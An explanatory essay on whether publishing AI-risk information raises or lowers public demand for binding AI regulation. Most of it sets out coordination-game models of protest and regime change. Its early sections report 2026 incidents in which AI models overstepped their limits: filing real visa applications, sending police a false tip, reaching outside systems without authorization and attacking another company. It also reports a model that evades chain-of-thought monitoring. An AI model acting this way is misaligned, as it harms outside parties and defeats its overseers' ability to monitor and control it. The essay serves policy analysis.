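# Does Public Disclosure of AI Risks Strengthen or Weaken Demand for Regulation?

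## What counts as disclosure of AI risk and as collective demand for rules?

Disclosure means making information about AI risks available to the public. Companies that build advanced AI publish a good deal about the harm their products might do, government testers publish some of their findings, and employees who have lost faith in their employer's precautions sometimes go to the press with their concerns. A confidential report from a company to a government does not count, because citizens learn nothing from it.

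Many people who worry about AI hope that disclosure will lead to binding rules, meaning legal duties backed by penalties, rather than voluntary commitments. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, describe years of warnings from safety researchers that moved neither the public nor governments. Some security experts told them it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania, to put enough pressure on policymakers. They meant pressure from collective demand, which is citizens' joint push for binding rules through votes, petitions, protest or contact with lawmakers.

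A warning can also weaken demand for rules. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay arguing that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. Bond (2026) reported in *AI CEOs call for industry slowdown* that Amodei urged companies and governments to slow down together, and that Sam Altman, head of the rival company OpenAI, agreed. One reader of the essay might decide that the danger is real and back a law. Another might notice that both companies promised to let in independent evaluators, and conclude that the people in charge are already handling the problem. A third might focus on Amodei's remark that "the world has to work together", think of the rivalry between the United States and China, and decide that a law passed in one country would achieve little.

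Public reactions were about as varied. In The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, the computer scientist David Krueger welcomed "more political will for action" but thought regulation was too weak and wanted an international moratorium. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. Some investors suspected the largest firms wanted rules that would keep out smaller competitors. President Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax".

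### The kinds of disclosure

The most routine kind of disclosure is the published evaluation, a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, usually run by the developer or an outside tester. Developers gather the results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when the company released its model GPT-6 Astra, gives readers evidence for both alarm and reassurance. It rates the model "Critical" on the company's own scale of cyber risk, meaning that with the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. It also describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, meaning more apt to respect the limits people set for it. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags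 for serious misbehavior as its predecessor. But it was also harder to monitor, because it was less likely to write anything incriminating in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that human and automated monitors check.

OpenAI also revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) after publishing it. According to the card's change log, the company added a caution six days after publication that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, so people who read the card on launch day did not see that caution. Later that month, the company corrected some health scores after finding a fault in its test setup.

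Incident reports describe events in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its set limits, in use or during testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. Testers had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed a total of 20 incomplete visa applications over two separate months, none of which the department processed.

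Such reports mix facts with the company's judgment of how much those facts matter. In one case, another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, Anthropic called the real-world impact of these cases "minimal", while the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

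Official definitions are narrower than everyday use. That same month three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. Hoefer explains that the agencies count such an event even if it affects nobody outside the company, but exclude cases in which an attacker steered the model. They also define a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one. The guidance gives companies channels for sharing information about both with the agencies. That information counts as disclosure only if somebody then publishes it.

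Warnings from insiders also count as disclosure, whether they still run a company or have just left one. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Former employees had given similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that it was new for two senior researchers still at Anthropic to back Coxon in public. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent.

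How much an audience believes a warning depends partly on what the speaker stands to gain. Kahn and Forlini note that many people see alarming statements from AI companies as marketing, since a model that can hack a company by itself also sounds like a very capable product. Coxon expected this criticism and denied that the posts were a "marketing stunt". A resignation is harder to dismiss as marketing than an executive's essay, though skeptics can still do so.

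When information leaks, the company doesn't control the timing or the wording. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026) cited more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said many employees no longer believed that anyone could release the two companies' unreleased models safely. Outsiders can't question unnamed sources, so documents are stronger evidence. For *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story that ran under that title in DT Next, reporters saw emails in which two employees warned executives about poor monitoring of tests. The warnings came months before OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

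### Concern, support, action and law

Discussions of the public's response often conflate four outcomes: concern (how much people worry about AI), support for binding rules (whether they would favor a law), political action (what they do about it), and enacted law (what a legislature passes). Surveys can measure concern and support, while evidence of action includes signatures, ballots, letters, and crowds. Collective demand in the strict sense begins with action, because support that nobody voices puts no pressure on lawmakers.

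One of these does not always lead to the next. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, had good reason for alarm after the attack, but he told Kahn and Forlini that defenders need open models with no restrictions, because the guardrails on commercial ones had blocked legitimate security work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's top scientist, warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and, according to The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026), expected developers to respond by slowing down voluntarily. Both were worried, but neither was asking for legislation. A poll in which most people say AI frightens them therefore doesn't show what they want done about it.

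Support can fail to become action simply because acting takes more effort. Someone can tell a pollster they favor a law in a few seconds, but joining a campaign takes evenings and perhaps money, and people have little reason to join if they expect few others to. People can also act for reasons that have little to do with safety disclosures. The National traces part of the American backlash against AI to data centers, electricity bills and the fear of losing jobs, which together made the technology a central issue in the November 2026 midterm elections. A vote for a candidate who promises AI rules may therefore not be a response to anything disclosed in a system card.

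Action does not determine what becomes law, either. In July 2026 staff at the leading AI companies petitioned the US government to support a way of deliberately pacing AI development; The National counted more than 1,100 signatories and Nolan more than 1,300. Because the signatories were insiders, the petition is weak evidence about the wider public. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reported that, after the November leak, Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the worried employees and Senator Brian Schatz thought it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the next year. Making such statements is much easier for a politician than passing a bill, which in the United States normally needs the president's signature. In remarks Bond covered, Trump responded to the September warnings by saying that people were "bringing up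 things that won't happen".

Governments also act on AI without public pressure. According to Kahn and Forlini, a powerful Anthropic model called Mythos alarmed national security officials in April 2026, and in June Trump issued an executive order inviting companies to submit new models for testing 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out reading it as a mandatory licensing scheme. That same week, the government temporarily imposed export controls on Mythos and a related model. Before crediting a new rule to public pressure, researchers have to exclude the possibility that a disclosure alarmed a few officials and the public played little part.

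### What people can learn from a disclosure

One warning can affect people in different ways, and separating the things they learn from it helps explain why. In *When Can Citizen Communication Hinder Successful Revolution?*, Shadmehr and Bernhardt (2017) use a theoretical model to study citizens who must decide whether to revolt without knowing if the new regime would be better than the old. Talking to each other makes it easier for these citizens to act together, but it also spreads any bad news they have about the new regime, which can discourage them from revolting.

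A campaign for AI rules is much tamer, but it has the same parts. The status quo is the present rules on AI, the alternative is the proposed binding rules, whose results are uncertain, and the change needs many people to push for it. The important difference is that the citizens in Shadmehr and Bernhardt's model already know how bad the status quo is, while most people don't know this about AI, and telling them is the most obvious thing a disclosure does. So people can learn how bad the status quo is, how good the alternative would be, and what other citizens think and will do.

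News about the status quo can be reassuring. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the models had reached the internet through a misconfiguration in an outside firm's test environment, and that the company was analyzing what had happened in depth. Someone who trusts the second post may feel less need for a law than they did before reading the first.

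Many warnings about AI risk also contain evidence about how well regulation would work, though people seldom think of them that way. If Astra can sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning, a law that requires such monitoring looks less valuable. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and Peter Wallich, a policy expert formerly at the UK's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most existing regulation does not cover the models companies use only in-house. One person will infer from these remarks that regulation does not address the problem, and another that it should cover more. The inference depends on which law each person has in mind, which a survey question about "regulation" in general will not measure.

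What people learn about their fellow citizens can also encourage or discourage them. *Communication Technology and Protest*, a set of formal models, finds that publicizing grievances against a government has an ambiguous effect, because citizens may learn that the government is more popular than they thought. In these models, information about when and where to protest nearly always increases turnout. By the same reasoning, a petition for AI rules that attracts few signatures could leave its supporters worse off than if nobody had started it.

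### Acting together

Other people's views matter so much here because pressing for a law is a coordination game, a situation in which acting is worthwhile only if enough others act too. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe gives the example of two friends on a crowded bus, one near the front door and one near the back. A mutual acquaintance shouts to them from the sidewalk. Each friend wants to get off for a drink if the other does, but would rather stay on than get off alone. When the doors open, they can't talk because of the crowd between them.

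Suppose both friends hear the shout but can't see each other. Each has a private signal, which is imperfect evidence seen by one person, and each stays on board, unsure whether the other heard. Now suppose the friend at the back sees the friend at the front look up. The friend at the back knows that both heard but still stays on, because the friend at the front may not know it. The shout becomes a public signal, which everyone sees and knows that everyone sees, only if their eyes meet. It is then common knowledge, which means that both know of it, both know that both know, and so on without end. They may still stay on board, because staying is the sensible choice if each expects the other to stay. Common knowledge therefore makes joint action possible but does not guarantee it.

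A large audience is not enough to make a signal public. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) gives the example of apartment residents who each watch an act of vandalism through a crack in the drapes. Every resident may know about it without knowing that anyone else does. Thousands of people who each read a system card alone are in much the same position. Coxon's posts came closer to a public signal, especially once news agencies had reported how many people saw them.

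People are fairly good at telling these situations apart. In one experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had participants read short stories, such as one about two neighbors who witness a car crash together, and rate how sure they were of what each character believed about the other's beliefs. When characters had witnessed an event together, participants were 87.7 percent confident that the characters knew of it, and still 72.5 percent confident about beliefs nested six levels deep. Their confidence was far lower when one character had learned of the event without the other's knowledge. Even then, participants judged endlessly nested beliefs to be justified 23.3 percent of the time, so people sometimes think a fact is common knowledge when it is not.

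Unlike citizens considering an AI law, Chwe's two friends already know they would enjoy the outcome, a drink with their acquaintance. If they were unsure and could talk to each other, one might mention that the acquaintance was poor company last time, and both would stay on the bus. According to Shadmehr and Bernhardt, talking can turn people against a change while they are still deciding whether it is worth having, but it mostly helps them get the change once they have decided they want it.

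## Why can public information help citizens act together?

Suppose everyone who cares about AI already wants binding rules, and the only doubt is whether enough of them will push for them at the same time. The standard model of this problem comes from research on financial crises. In *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, Morris and Shin (1998) studied speculators deciding whether to bet against a currency while the government tries to hold its exchange rate. The sellers profit if enough of them sell to make the government give up, and lose money if it can defend the rate. Economists have since used the same structure to study bank runs and political change. The version in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) has simpler payoffs and is easier to apply to a campaign for a law.

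### The game

A very large number of citizens each choose whether to act or stay home. Those who act give up c, a number between 0 and 1. If the effort succeeds, each of them receives a benefit of 1, for a net gain of 1 − c. If it fails, they lose c. Those who stay home neither gain nor lose in either case. The effort succeeds if the share of citizens who act is at least θ (theta), which stands for the strength of the opposition.

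In a campaign for AI rules, the citizens are people who want a law, and acting might mean spending a Saturday at a protest. The cost c is the value they place on that Saturday, as a fraction of the value they place on having helped to win. θ combines all the obstacles to the law, such as company lobbying, hesitant legislators and a possible presidential veto. At θ = 0.6, the law passes if at least 60 percent of its supporters turn out. If θ is zero or less, it passes without any pressure, and if θ is above 1, it fails even if every supporter acts.

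The benefit of 1 needs explaining, because a law would also protect supporters who stayed home. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) divides the value of success into a part that everyone enjoys and a part that only participants get. *A Model of Protests, Revolution, and Information* (Barbera and Jackson, 2019) describes the participants' part as the warm glow of having been there, like the pride of people who marched with Martin Luther King. Only this part can make acting worth the effort, since one person among millions has almost no effect on the result. Someone who would get no satisfaction from having helped pass an AI law will therefore stay home, however much they learn about everyone else.

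If one of the remaining citizens thinks the effort will succeed with probability p, acting is worth p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c on average, which simplifies to p − c. So it makes sense to act when p is at least c. If c = 0.3, for example, the citizen must think the chance of success is at least 30 percent.

### When everyone knows how strong the opposition is

Let c be 0.3 and θ be 0.8, and suppose this is common knowledge because everyone watched the same broadcast. If each supporter expects all the others to turn out, each expects to win and gain 0.7, so they all turn out and the law passes. But if each expects the others to stay home, each expects to lose 0.3 by turning out alone, so nobody does. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning no one could do better by changing only their own choice.

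The same two equilibria exist for every θ above 0 and up to 1. In the more active one, the effort succeeds whenever θ is below 1, which covers every case where success is possible. In the other, the effort fails throughout this range. Public information therefore allows people to act together but doesn't ensure that they will, as with the two friends on the bus. The payoffs don't determine which equilibrium a society ends up in. Bueno de Mesquita attributes that to culture and history, which for AI would include whether earlier campaigns over technology had drawn large crowds into the streets.

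### When each citizen has only a private estimate

Now suppose there is no broadcast. Each citizen initially considers every value of θ equally likely (a flat prior), then receives a private signal equal to the true value plus a small random error. Citizens with low estimates will act because they think the opposition is weak, and those with high estimates won't act. At some estimate in between, a citizen finds the two choices equally attractive.

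This borderline citizen doesn't know whether their own estimate is high or low compared with other people's. Perhaps nearly everyone got a lower number and will act, or perhaps hardly anyone did. With a flat prior, the share of citizens below the borderline is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Let θ* be the tipping point, the strongest opposition the citizens can still beat. At the tipping point the share who act is just enough, so it equals θ*, and the effort succeeds whenever the share is θ* or more. The borderline citizen gives that a probability of 1 − θ*. Since acting and staying home are equally attractive to this citizen, the probability must also equal c. Therefore:

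θ* = 1 − c

Angeletos and colleagues show that the tipping point approaches 1 − c as citizens' private signals become very precise, whatever citizens believed beforehand, so the flat prior is not essential.

With c = 0.3, the effort now succeeds only if θ is below 0.7, compared with 1 in the active equilibrium under common knowledge. Better private estimates do not close this gap. Suppose the typical error is only 0.05. Citizens then act if their estimate of θ is below about 0.73. If θ is 0.6, more than 99 percent of them act and the effort easily succeeds. If θ is 0.8, only about 7 percent act and the effort fails, even though nearly everyone has correctly judged that the law could pass and each would gain 0.7 if they all acted.

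People whose estimates are above 1 consider the cause lost and stay home. Someone with an estimate of 0.98 thinks it could be won, but stays home too, realizing that many others probably have estimates above 1. Someone at 0.95 then expects lower turnout, and the same reasoning keeps people with lower and lower estimates at home, down to 0.7, where the odds are good enough to take the risk.

Morris and Shin attribute this to a lack of common knowledge. To apply their calculation here, suppose everyone's estimate of θ is accurate to within 0.02, and yours is 0.80. You can be sure that θ is below 1, that everyone knows this, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on for five levels, but you can't be sure at the sixth. In the model, even this remote doubt is enough to stop people from acting on a cause they all know they could win.

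The two tipping points always differ by c, the cost of acting, so public information matters most when that cost is high. For a petition with a cost of 0.05, the tipping point under private signals is 0.95, only slightly worse than the 1 under public information. For an action with a cost of 0.6, perhaps a strike that could lose people their jobs, it is 0.4.

The single tipping point rests on an assumption that may not hold for an AI law. Citizens must think it possible, however unlikely, that the opposition is so weak that the law would pass by itself. People who believe this will act whatever others do, which gives the next group a reason to act. Bueno de Mesquita's model has no such people, so total inaction is always an equilibrium, even when people have only private information.

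### Public news can also discourage

Morris and Shin recommend creating common knowledge through an announcement at something like a town hall meeting, because people who talk only in small groups will find common knowledge extremely difficult to reach. A televised hearing on AI would come close to such a meeting.

But the announcement has to concern θ, and most AI disclosures are about how dangerous the technology is. A vote count in Congress is direct evidence about θ. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also gave direct evidence when they appealed for an industry slowdown, which suggested that the companies might resist rules less than people had assumed. President Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax", which suggested more resistance to rules.

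Real public news is also less exact than a broadcast of the true θ. Under the condition that Angeletos and colleagues derive, a public estimate with a typical error of 0.1 can still bring back more than one equilibrium unless private estimates are about four times as accurate. When private evidence is good enough to leave a single equilibrium, public news moves the tipping point instead. With c still at 0.3, a typical private error of 0.05 and a typical public error of 0.2, their equations give a tipping point of about 0.83 if the public estimate puts θ at 0.5, and about 0.53 if it puts θ at 0.9.

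If the opposition's true strength, θ, is 0.6, a mistaken report of 0.9 is enough to defeat a campaign that would have won without a public report. Bad public news has such a large effect because each person concludes both that the opposition is stronger and that everyone else has become more pessimistic.

Governments can use this effect. When speculators were selling the Mexican peso in the 1990s, the Clinton administration announced a $40 billion rescue package. Morris and Shin thought the package worked more because it was so public than because of its size. The speculators, like the citizens here, had to act together, and they all learned at once that the other side was strong.

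A failed campaign is also public information. Angeletos and colleagues also consider citizens who can try repeatedly and who learn from each failure that θ is above the level they could have beaten. After a failure, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody tries again. If the failed attempt was as large as possible, another is impossible until people have received enough new information. If this is right, supporters of AI rules take a risk when they force an early vote on a bill, because a heavy public defeat could discourage people who would have joined a later attempt.

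### When people differ in how much they want the change

So far every supporter has valued success equally. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, citizens differ in how much they dislike the government, and they know only their own feelings. Economists call this a private-value game. The people who dislike the government most are keener to act because they have more to gain and because they take their own feelings as a sign that others probably feel the same way.

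Shadmehr and Bernhardt model this with two people who succeed only if both act, and anyone who acts alone faces a penalty. If they can talk, then in the most active equilibrium both act whenever both would gain. If they can't, each acts only when their own gain is large enough to justify the risk of acting alone. For example, suppose their gains average zero and combine a shared part and a personal part, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the penalty is 0.5. Without talking, each person acts only if their own gain is above about 0.9, and they succeed about 13 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they talk.

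Talking cannot prevent a success in this game. If both people would have acted without talking, both want the change, and they will still act after talking. Hearing that the other person is unwilling only saves you a wasted effort, since it tells you nothing about whether you would like the result. (This would be different if neither were sure that the change was an improvement.) Shadmehr and Bernhardt find the same result when citizens in the Morris–Shin game share what they know about θ. In both games, communication raises the chance of success, provided that citizens settle on the most active equilibrium.

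In Bueno de Mesquita's model, the public signal is violence by a revolutionary group, which can carry out attacks more easily when the population supports it. When attacks succeed more than people expected, sympathizers conclude that many others share their views and more of them join, while fewer join if there is less violence than expected. The same reasoning applies to any visible activity that depends on popular support, including a march for AI regulation. If organizers predict a crowd of 50,000 and only 10,000 people come, the prediction may discourage others from joining later by making support look weaker than expected.

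In Bueno de Mesquita's model, activists put in more effort where people are already inclined to join, because elsewhere their effort would be wasted. He warns that countries with busy activists will therefore tend to have larger uprisings even if the activists persuaded nobody. Similarly, a burst of AI activism just before a surge of public pressure would not by itself show that the activism caused the pressure.

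### When a little talk is worse than none

Public information reaches everyone, and in Shadmehr and Bernhardt's comparison everybody shares everything they know. But most political conversation takes place between a few people at a time. Barbera and Jackson show that such small-group conversations can make action impossible, even in a private-value game.

In Barbera and Jackson's numerical example, supporters of a change are either two-thirds or one-third of the population, and half the population must act for the change to succeed. Opponents never act. Suppose, for simplicity, that supporters gain as much from success as they lose from failure. They then act if they think success is at least 50 percent likely. Barbera and Jackson's numbers then imply that, before anyone considers their own views, there is a 44 percent chance that supporters are the majority.

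If nobody talks, each supporter treats their own opinion as a small piece of evidence and raises the estimate to 62 percent. That is enough, so they all act, and they succeed if they are the majority.

Suppose each person now meets one other person at random. A supporter who meets another supporter becomes 76 percent confident that supporters are the majority, while one who meets an opponent falls back to 44 percent and decides to stay home. Even if supporters are the majority, only two-thirds of them meet another supporter. Those confident supporters make up 44 percent of the population, less than the half they need. They can work out that too many others have lost confidence, so they stay home too, even though they know they are probably in the majority.

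With two meetings each, the effort can succeed again. A supporter who meets one supporter and one opponent is back at 62 percent and will act. Only supporters who meet two opponents drop out, so 59 percent of the population turns out if supporters are the majority. Barbera and Jackson prove that with enough meetings there is always an equilibrium in which the effort succeeds almost every time supporters are the majority, as long as people don't meet only those on their own side.

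Talking mainly to like-minded people can help citizens act together when each person has only one conversation. If at least a quarter of the meetings between supporters and opponents were instead between people on the same side, enough supporters would stay confident for the effort to succeed. But people learn less from these conversations, and those who don't realize how one-sided their circle is will overestimate support for their side. For instance, people who discuss AI mostly with colleagues in the field could easily overestimate public demand for a law.

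Barbera and Jackson think a poll showing how many people support a change would often not be enough, because some supporters would never do anything for it. Attending a protest takes effort, so turnout is evidence of how many people are willing to act. Barbera and Jackson describe a sequence in which the most committed supporters protest first, when taking part is fairly easy, and the moderates decide whether to join the main effort after seeing the size of the crowd.

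### Evidence from dictatorships

The political scientists James Hollyer, Peter Rosendorff and James Vreeland tested whether public information makes mass protest more likely. They reasoned that citizens can learn from published economic statistics how well their government is doing, and that they know everyone else can see the same figures. In dictatorships, where elections reveal little about what people think, this shared knowledge could give discontented citizens what they need to act together.

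A 2015 analysis compared how long autocratic governments lasted with how open they were, measured by which of 240 statistics each government reported to the World Bank. The openness data covered 125 countries from 1980 to 2010. A government one standard deviation more open than another had a 40 to 50 percent higher risk, in any given year, of falling to a popular revolt or giving way to democracy. The estimate was similar in all the statistical models but imprecise. The p-values, which measure how easily chance alone could produce such a result, ranged from 0.05 to 0.17, and researchers usually want 0.05 or less.

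More open autocracies also had more general strikes and antigovernment demonstrations. They did not have more assassinations or guerrilla movements, and their rulers faced a lower risk of losing power in a coup. This contrast is the study's best evidence for the coordination theory. Openness went together with the kinds of unrest that need large crowds, whereas a few officers planning a coup can coordinate without published data. If open governments were simply weak, they should have been vulnerable to every kind of attack.

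The evidence was weaker for another prediction, that poor economic growth would be more dangerous to a government that publishes its figures. The estimates were in the predicted direction but were too uncertain to rule out chance.

The three researchers acknowledge that these are correlations. Openness varied much more between countries than within any one country over time, so a lasting difference between open and closed regimes could explain part of the result. Other theorists reworked the model behind the study and argued that the risk of being overthrown might instead influence how open a ruler is. In their analysis, a ruler who is safe should keep quiet, while one who will probably be overthrown anyway should publish more and hope for good news. They also noted that in this model the state of the economy doesn't affect what a citizen gains by revolting. The statistics work only as a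 cue that everyone can see, and any other public cue would work as well if people expected each other to respond to it.

The findings are also hard to apply to the United States or Europe. Princeton SPIA's *Q&A*, an interview about a later book by the same three researchers, reports that transparency makes democracies more stable but may make autocracies less stable. The researchers explain that voters who learn that a government is performing badly can remove it at the next election, and that elections already show people how many others are unhappy. Citizens of a democracy may therefore learn less about each other from an AI disclosure than citizens of a dictatorship learn from economic figures. Any pressure the disclosure creates may appear more in votes than in street protests.

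## When does sharing information weaken the push for change?

Citizens who are sure they want a change only need to know whether enough others will join them. But people often can't be sure, because changes that look promising can turn out badly. In spring 2013, two years after Egypt's uprising, fewer than 13 percent of Egyptians regarded the Arab Spring as a victory, according to survey data that Shadmehr and Bernhardt cite. People with doubts like these may talk each other out of acting. Talking also helps people act together, and Shadmehr and Bernhardt work out when the discouraging effect outweighs this benefit.

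### Two citizens and an uncertain change

Their game has two citizens, and the change happens only if both act. The table gives both payoffs, with your own first.

| | The other acts | The other stays home |
|---|---|---|
| **You act** | R, R | s − μ, s |
| **You stay home** | s, s − μ | s, s |

Both citizens know that the status quo is worth s. A successful change is worth R to each of them, but neither knows R. They initially expect R to be 0 on average, so the status quo looks worse than the change if s is negative and better if s is positive. Anyone who acts alone also incurs a penalty μ (mu). Before deciding, each citizen receives a private signal equal to R plus a random error.

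Suppose that R and the two errors each have a variance of 1 and that the penalty is zero. A citizen who has only one signal should then estimate R at half the signal's value, because the signal is so noisy. Citizens who share their signals should estimate R at a third of the two signals' sum, and they act together if this estimate is above s.

Suppose the status quo is bad, with s = −1, and both signals are −1.8. If the citizens don't talk, each estimates R at −0.9, slightly better than the status quo, so both act and the change goes through. If they talk, they estimate R at −1.2, worse than the status quo, so neither acts. Without talking, each attributes much of the bad news to error, which is harder to do when someone else has independently received the same news.

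Sharing information can also bring about a change that would otherwise fail. If two citizens receive signals of −2.5 and 1 and don't share them, the one with the lower signal doesn't act and nothing changes. If they do share them, their joint estimate is −0.5, so both act.

### What talking changes

Talking helps the two citizens coordinate, so neither acts alone by mistake or stays home when the other is willing to act. It also pools their information, so each judges R more accurately.

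Shadmehr and Bernhardt call the remaining effect learning in equilibrium. Suppose the status quo is fairly good, with s = 1, and a citizen who can't talk to the other has a signal of 1.2. This citizen estimates R at only 0.6 but acts anyway. If the other stays home, the citizen loses nothing by acting. If the other acts too, the other must have seen something encouraging, and the change is probably better than it looked. By acting, the citizen makes the outcome depend on the other person's evidence too. People who can ask each other have no reason to take this gamble, so talking removes one motive for acting. *Collective Action with Uncertain Payoffs* (Shadmehr and Bernhardt, 2011) had already found that public signals can make a revolt less likely for this kind of reason.

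Putting the numbers above into the model's equations separates the three effects. The first row of this table gives the chance of success without talking, and the last row gives it with talking. The two rows between are hypothetical cases that add the effects one at a time.

| What each citizen relies on | s = −1 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Own signal, plus what the other's action would imply | 90.4% | 9.9% |
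| Own signal only | 86.6% | 2.3% |
| One signal that both can see | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| Both signals | 89.0% | 11.0% |

When citizens stop learning from each other's actions, the chance of success falls by about 4 percentage points under the bad status quo and about 8 under the good one. Seeing the same evidence solves the coordination problem and raises the chance by between 5 and 6 points in both cases. A second signal is the only step whose effect changes direction with the status quo, lowering the chance by about 3 points when it is bad and raising it by about 3 when it is good.

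Overall, talking lowers the chance of success from 90.4 to 89.0 percent when s = −1 and raises it from 9.9 to 11.0 percent when s = 1. These differences are too small for campaigners to notice or for researchers to detect in data on real revolutions.

### Why a worse status quo makes evidence discouraging

With no evidence, the two citizens would expect R to be 0. If s = −1, they would then be certain to act, so evidence can't make them more likely to act. One shared signal lowers the chance to 92 percent, because the signal is sometimes bad enough to change their minds, and two signals lower it to 89 percent. If they could observe R exactly, they would act 84 percent of the time, because the change is worse than the status quo in the other 16 percent of cases. If s = 1, the chance starts at zero and rises to 8 percent with one signal, 11 percent with two, and 16 percent if they observe R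 exactly.

When people already lean toward a change, new information can alter their decision only by turning them against it, and the reverse is true when they lean against it. Shadmehr and Bernhardt prove a general version of this in their Lemma 1, which states that when citizens communicate, more accurate signals lower the chance of success if s is below the expected value of R and raise it if s is above. More accurate signals carry more weight, but they are also less likely to be wildly wrong, so fewer people receive a false signal that the change would be terrible. The proof shows that the extra weight has the larger effect.

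*Communication Technology and Protest* contains a similar result, although its model assumes that citizens are unsure how unpopular the regime is. In that model, making grievances easier to air raises the chance of protest only when protest would otherwise be unlikely, and lowers it when protest is already likely. The paper uses this result to explain why East Germans who could watch West German television did not become more pessimistic about their own government. Television would have made them more pessimistic only if it had shown the regime to be worse than they already believed.

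### When the effect is large

Shadmehr and Bernhardt's main theorem, Proposition 1, implies that if talking doesn't distort citizens' signals, it lowers the chance of success when the status quo is bad enough and raises it when the status quo is good enough. But when the status quo is terrible, citizens almost always act whether they talk or not, so the difference that talking makes to the chance of success shrinks toward zero in the extreme cases the theorem covers. With the variances used here, the difference is largest near s = −1, where it equals the 1.4 points in the table.

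A modest penalty for acting alone removes even that harm from talking. At s = −1, a penalty of about 0.25 makes talking neutral, and a larger one makes it helpful, because people who can talk no longer fear the penalty. When the status quo is good, fear of acting alone can stop people who can't talk from ever acting. Shadmehr and Bernhardt calculate that with a penalty of only 0.1, this happens once s exceeds about 1.4.

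Talking may spread rumors and exaggerations as well as evidence. In the model, these distortions are extra noise in the shared signals. According to Proposition 1, talking discourages action under a very bad status quo only if the shared signals have less than twice the error variance of the private ones. At exactly twice, two shared signals are only as informative as one private signal, so citizens gain no accuracy by pooling them.

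These results all come from a two-player game, but a campaign for a law involves millions of people. Shadmehr and Bernhardt therefore add a version with a very large number of citizens, where the change succeeds if more than a certain share of them act. They again prove that communication lowers the chance of success when the status quo is bad enough, and the effect can be large in this version. If half the population must act, s is −1 and there is no penalty, the change succeeds 98.5 percent of the time when citizens can't communicate and 84.1 percent when they can. With a penalty of 1, the chance of success without communication is still about 98 percent.

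The gap is wider because a large population that shares its evidence learns R exactly, while an isolated citizen has only one noisy signal. Suppose R is −1.5, so the change would make everyone worse off. The typical citizen receives a signal of about −1.5, estimates R at −0.75 and concludes that the change would be an improvement. About three-quarters of the population act, and they get a change they would have rejected if they had shared their evidence.

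With no penalty, talking lowers the chance of success in this version even when the status quo is good. At s = 1, the change succeeds about 30 percent of the time without talking and 16 percent with it. But with a penalty of just 0.2, nobody acts if people can't talk, while the change still succeeds 16 percent of the time if they can. So talking mainly discourages people when the status quo is bad or acting carries little risk, and mainly helps when the status quo is tolerable and acting is risky.

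In the many-citizen version, though, people who stay home keep the status quo payoff s even if the change succeeds. This assumption gives individuals a reason to care about their choice, which they would otherwise lack in so large a crowd. But people can't opt out of a law by staying home, so the 14-point gap is a poor guide to how much talking would matter in a real campaign.

### What the result assumes

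The theorem assumes common values, meaning that R is the same for everyone. Shadmehr and Bernhardt defend this assumption by observing that a revolution that goes badly for one activist usually goes badly for others. In the private-value and Morris–Shin games, where citizens already know what they would gain, sharing all information never reduces the chance of success.

Common values also explain why people tell the truth. Both citizens want to act if R is above s and to stay home if it isn't, so neither gains by misleading the other. This wouldn't hold if one of them would benefit from the change regardless of how it affected the other.

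The comparison also assumes that citizens who talk settle on the most active equilibrium. Shadmehr and Bernhardt choose this equilibrium because it is the worst case for a ruler who lets people talk. If talking lowers the chance of success even in this case, it would lower that chance more in any less active equilibrium.

Talking makes the citizens better off in this model even when it leads to fewer successes. With s = −1 and no penalty, each of the two citizens has an expected payoff of about 0.033 without talking and 0.044 with it. They act together less often when they talk, but they give up only changes that their combined evidence counts against. If better information reduced demand for an AI law in the same way, people might have correctly recognized a bad law, so the drop in demand would not show that publishing the information was a mistake.

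### When someone else might do the work

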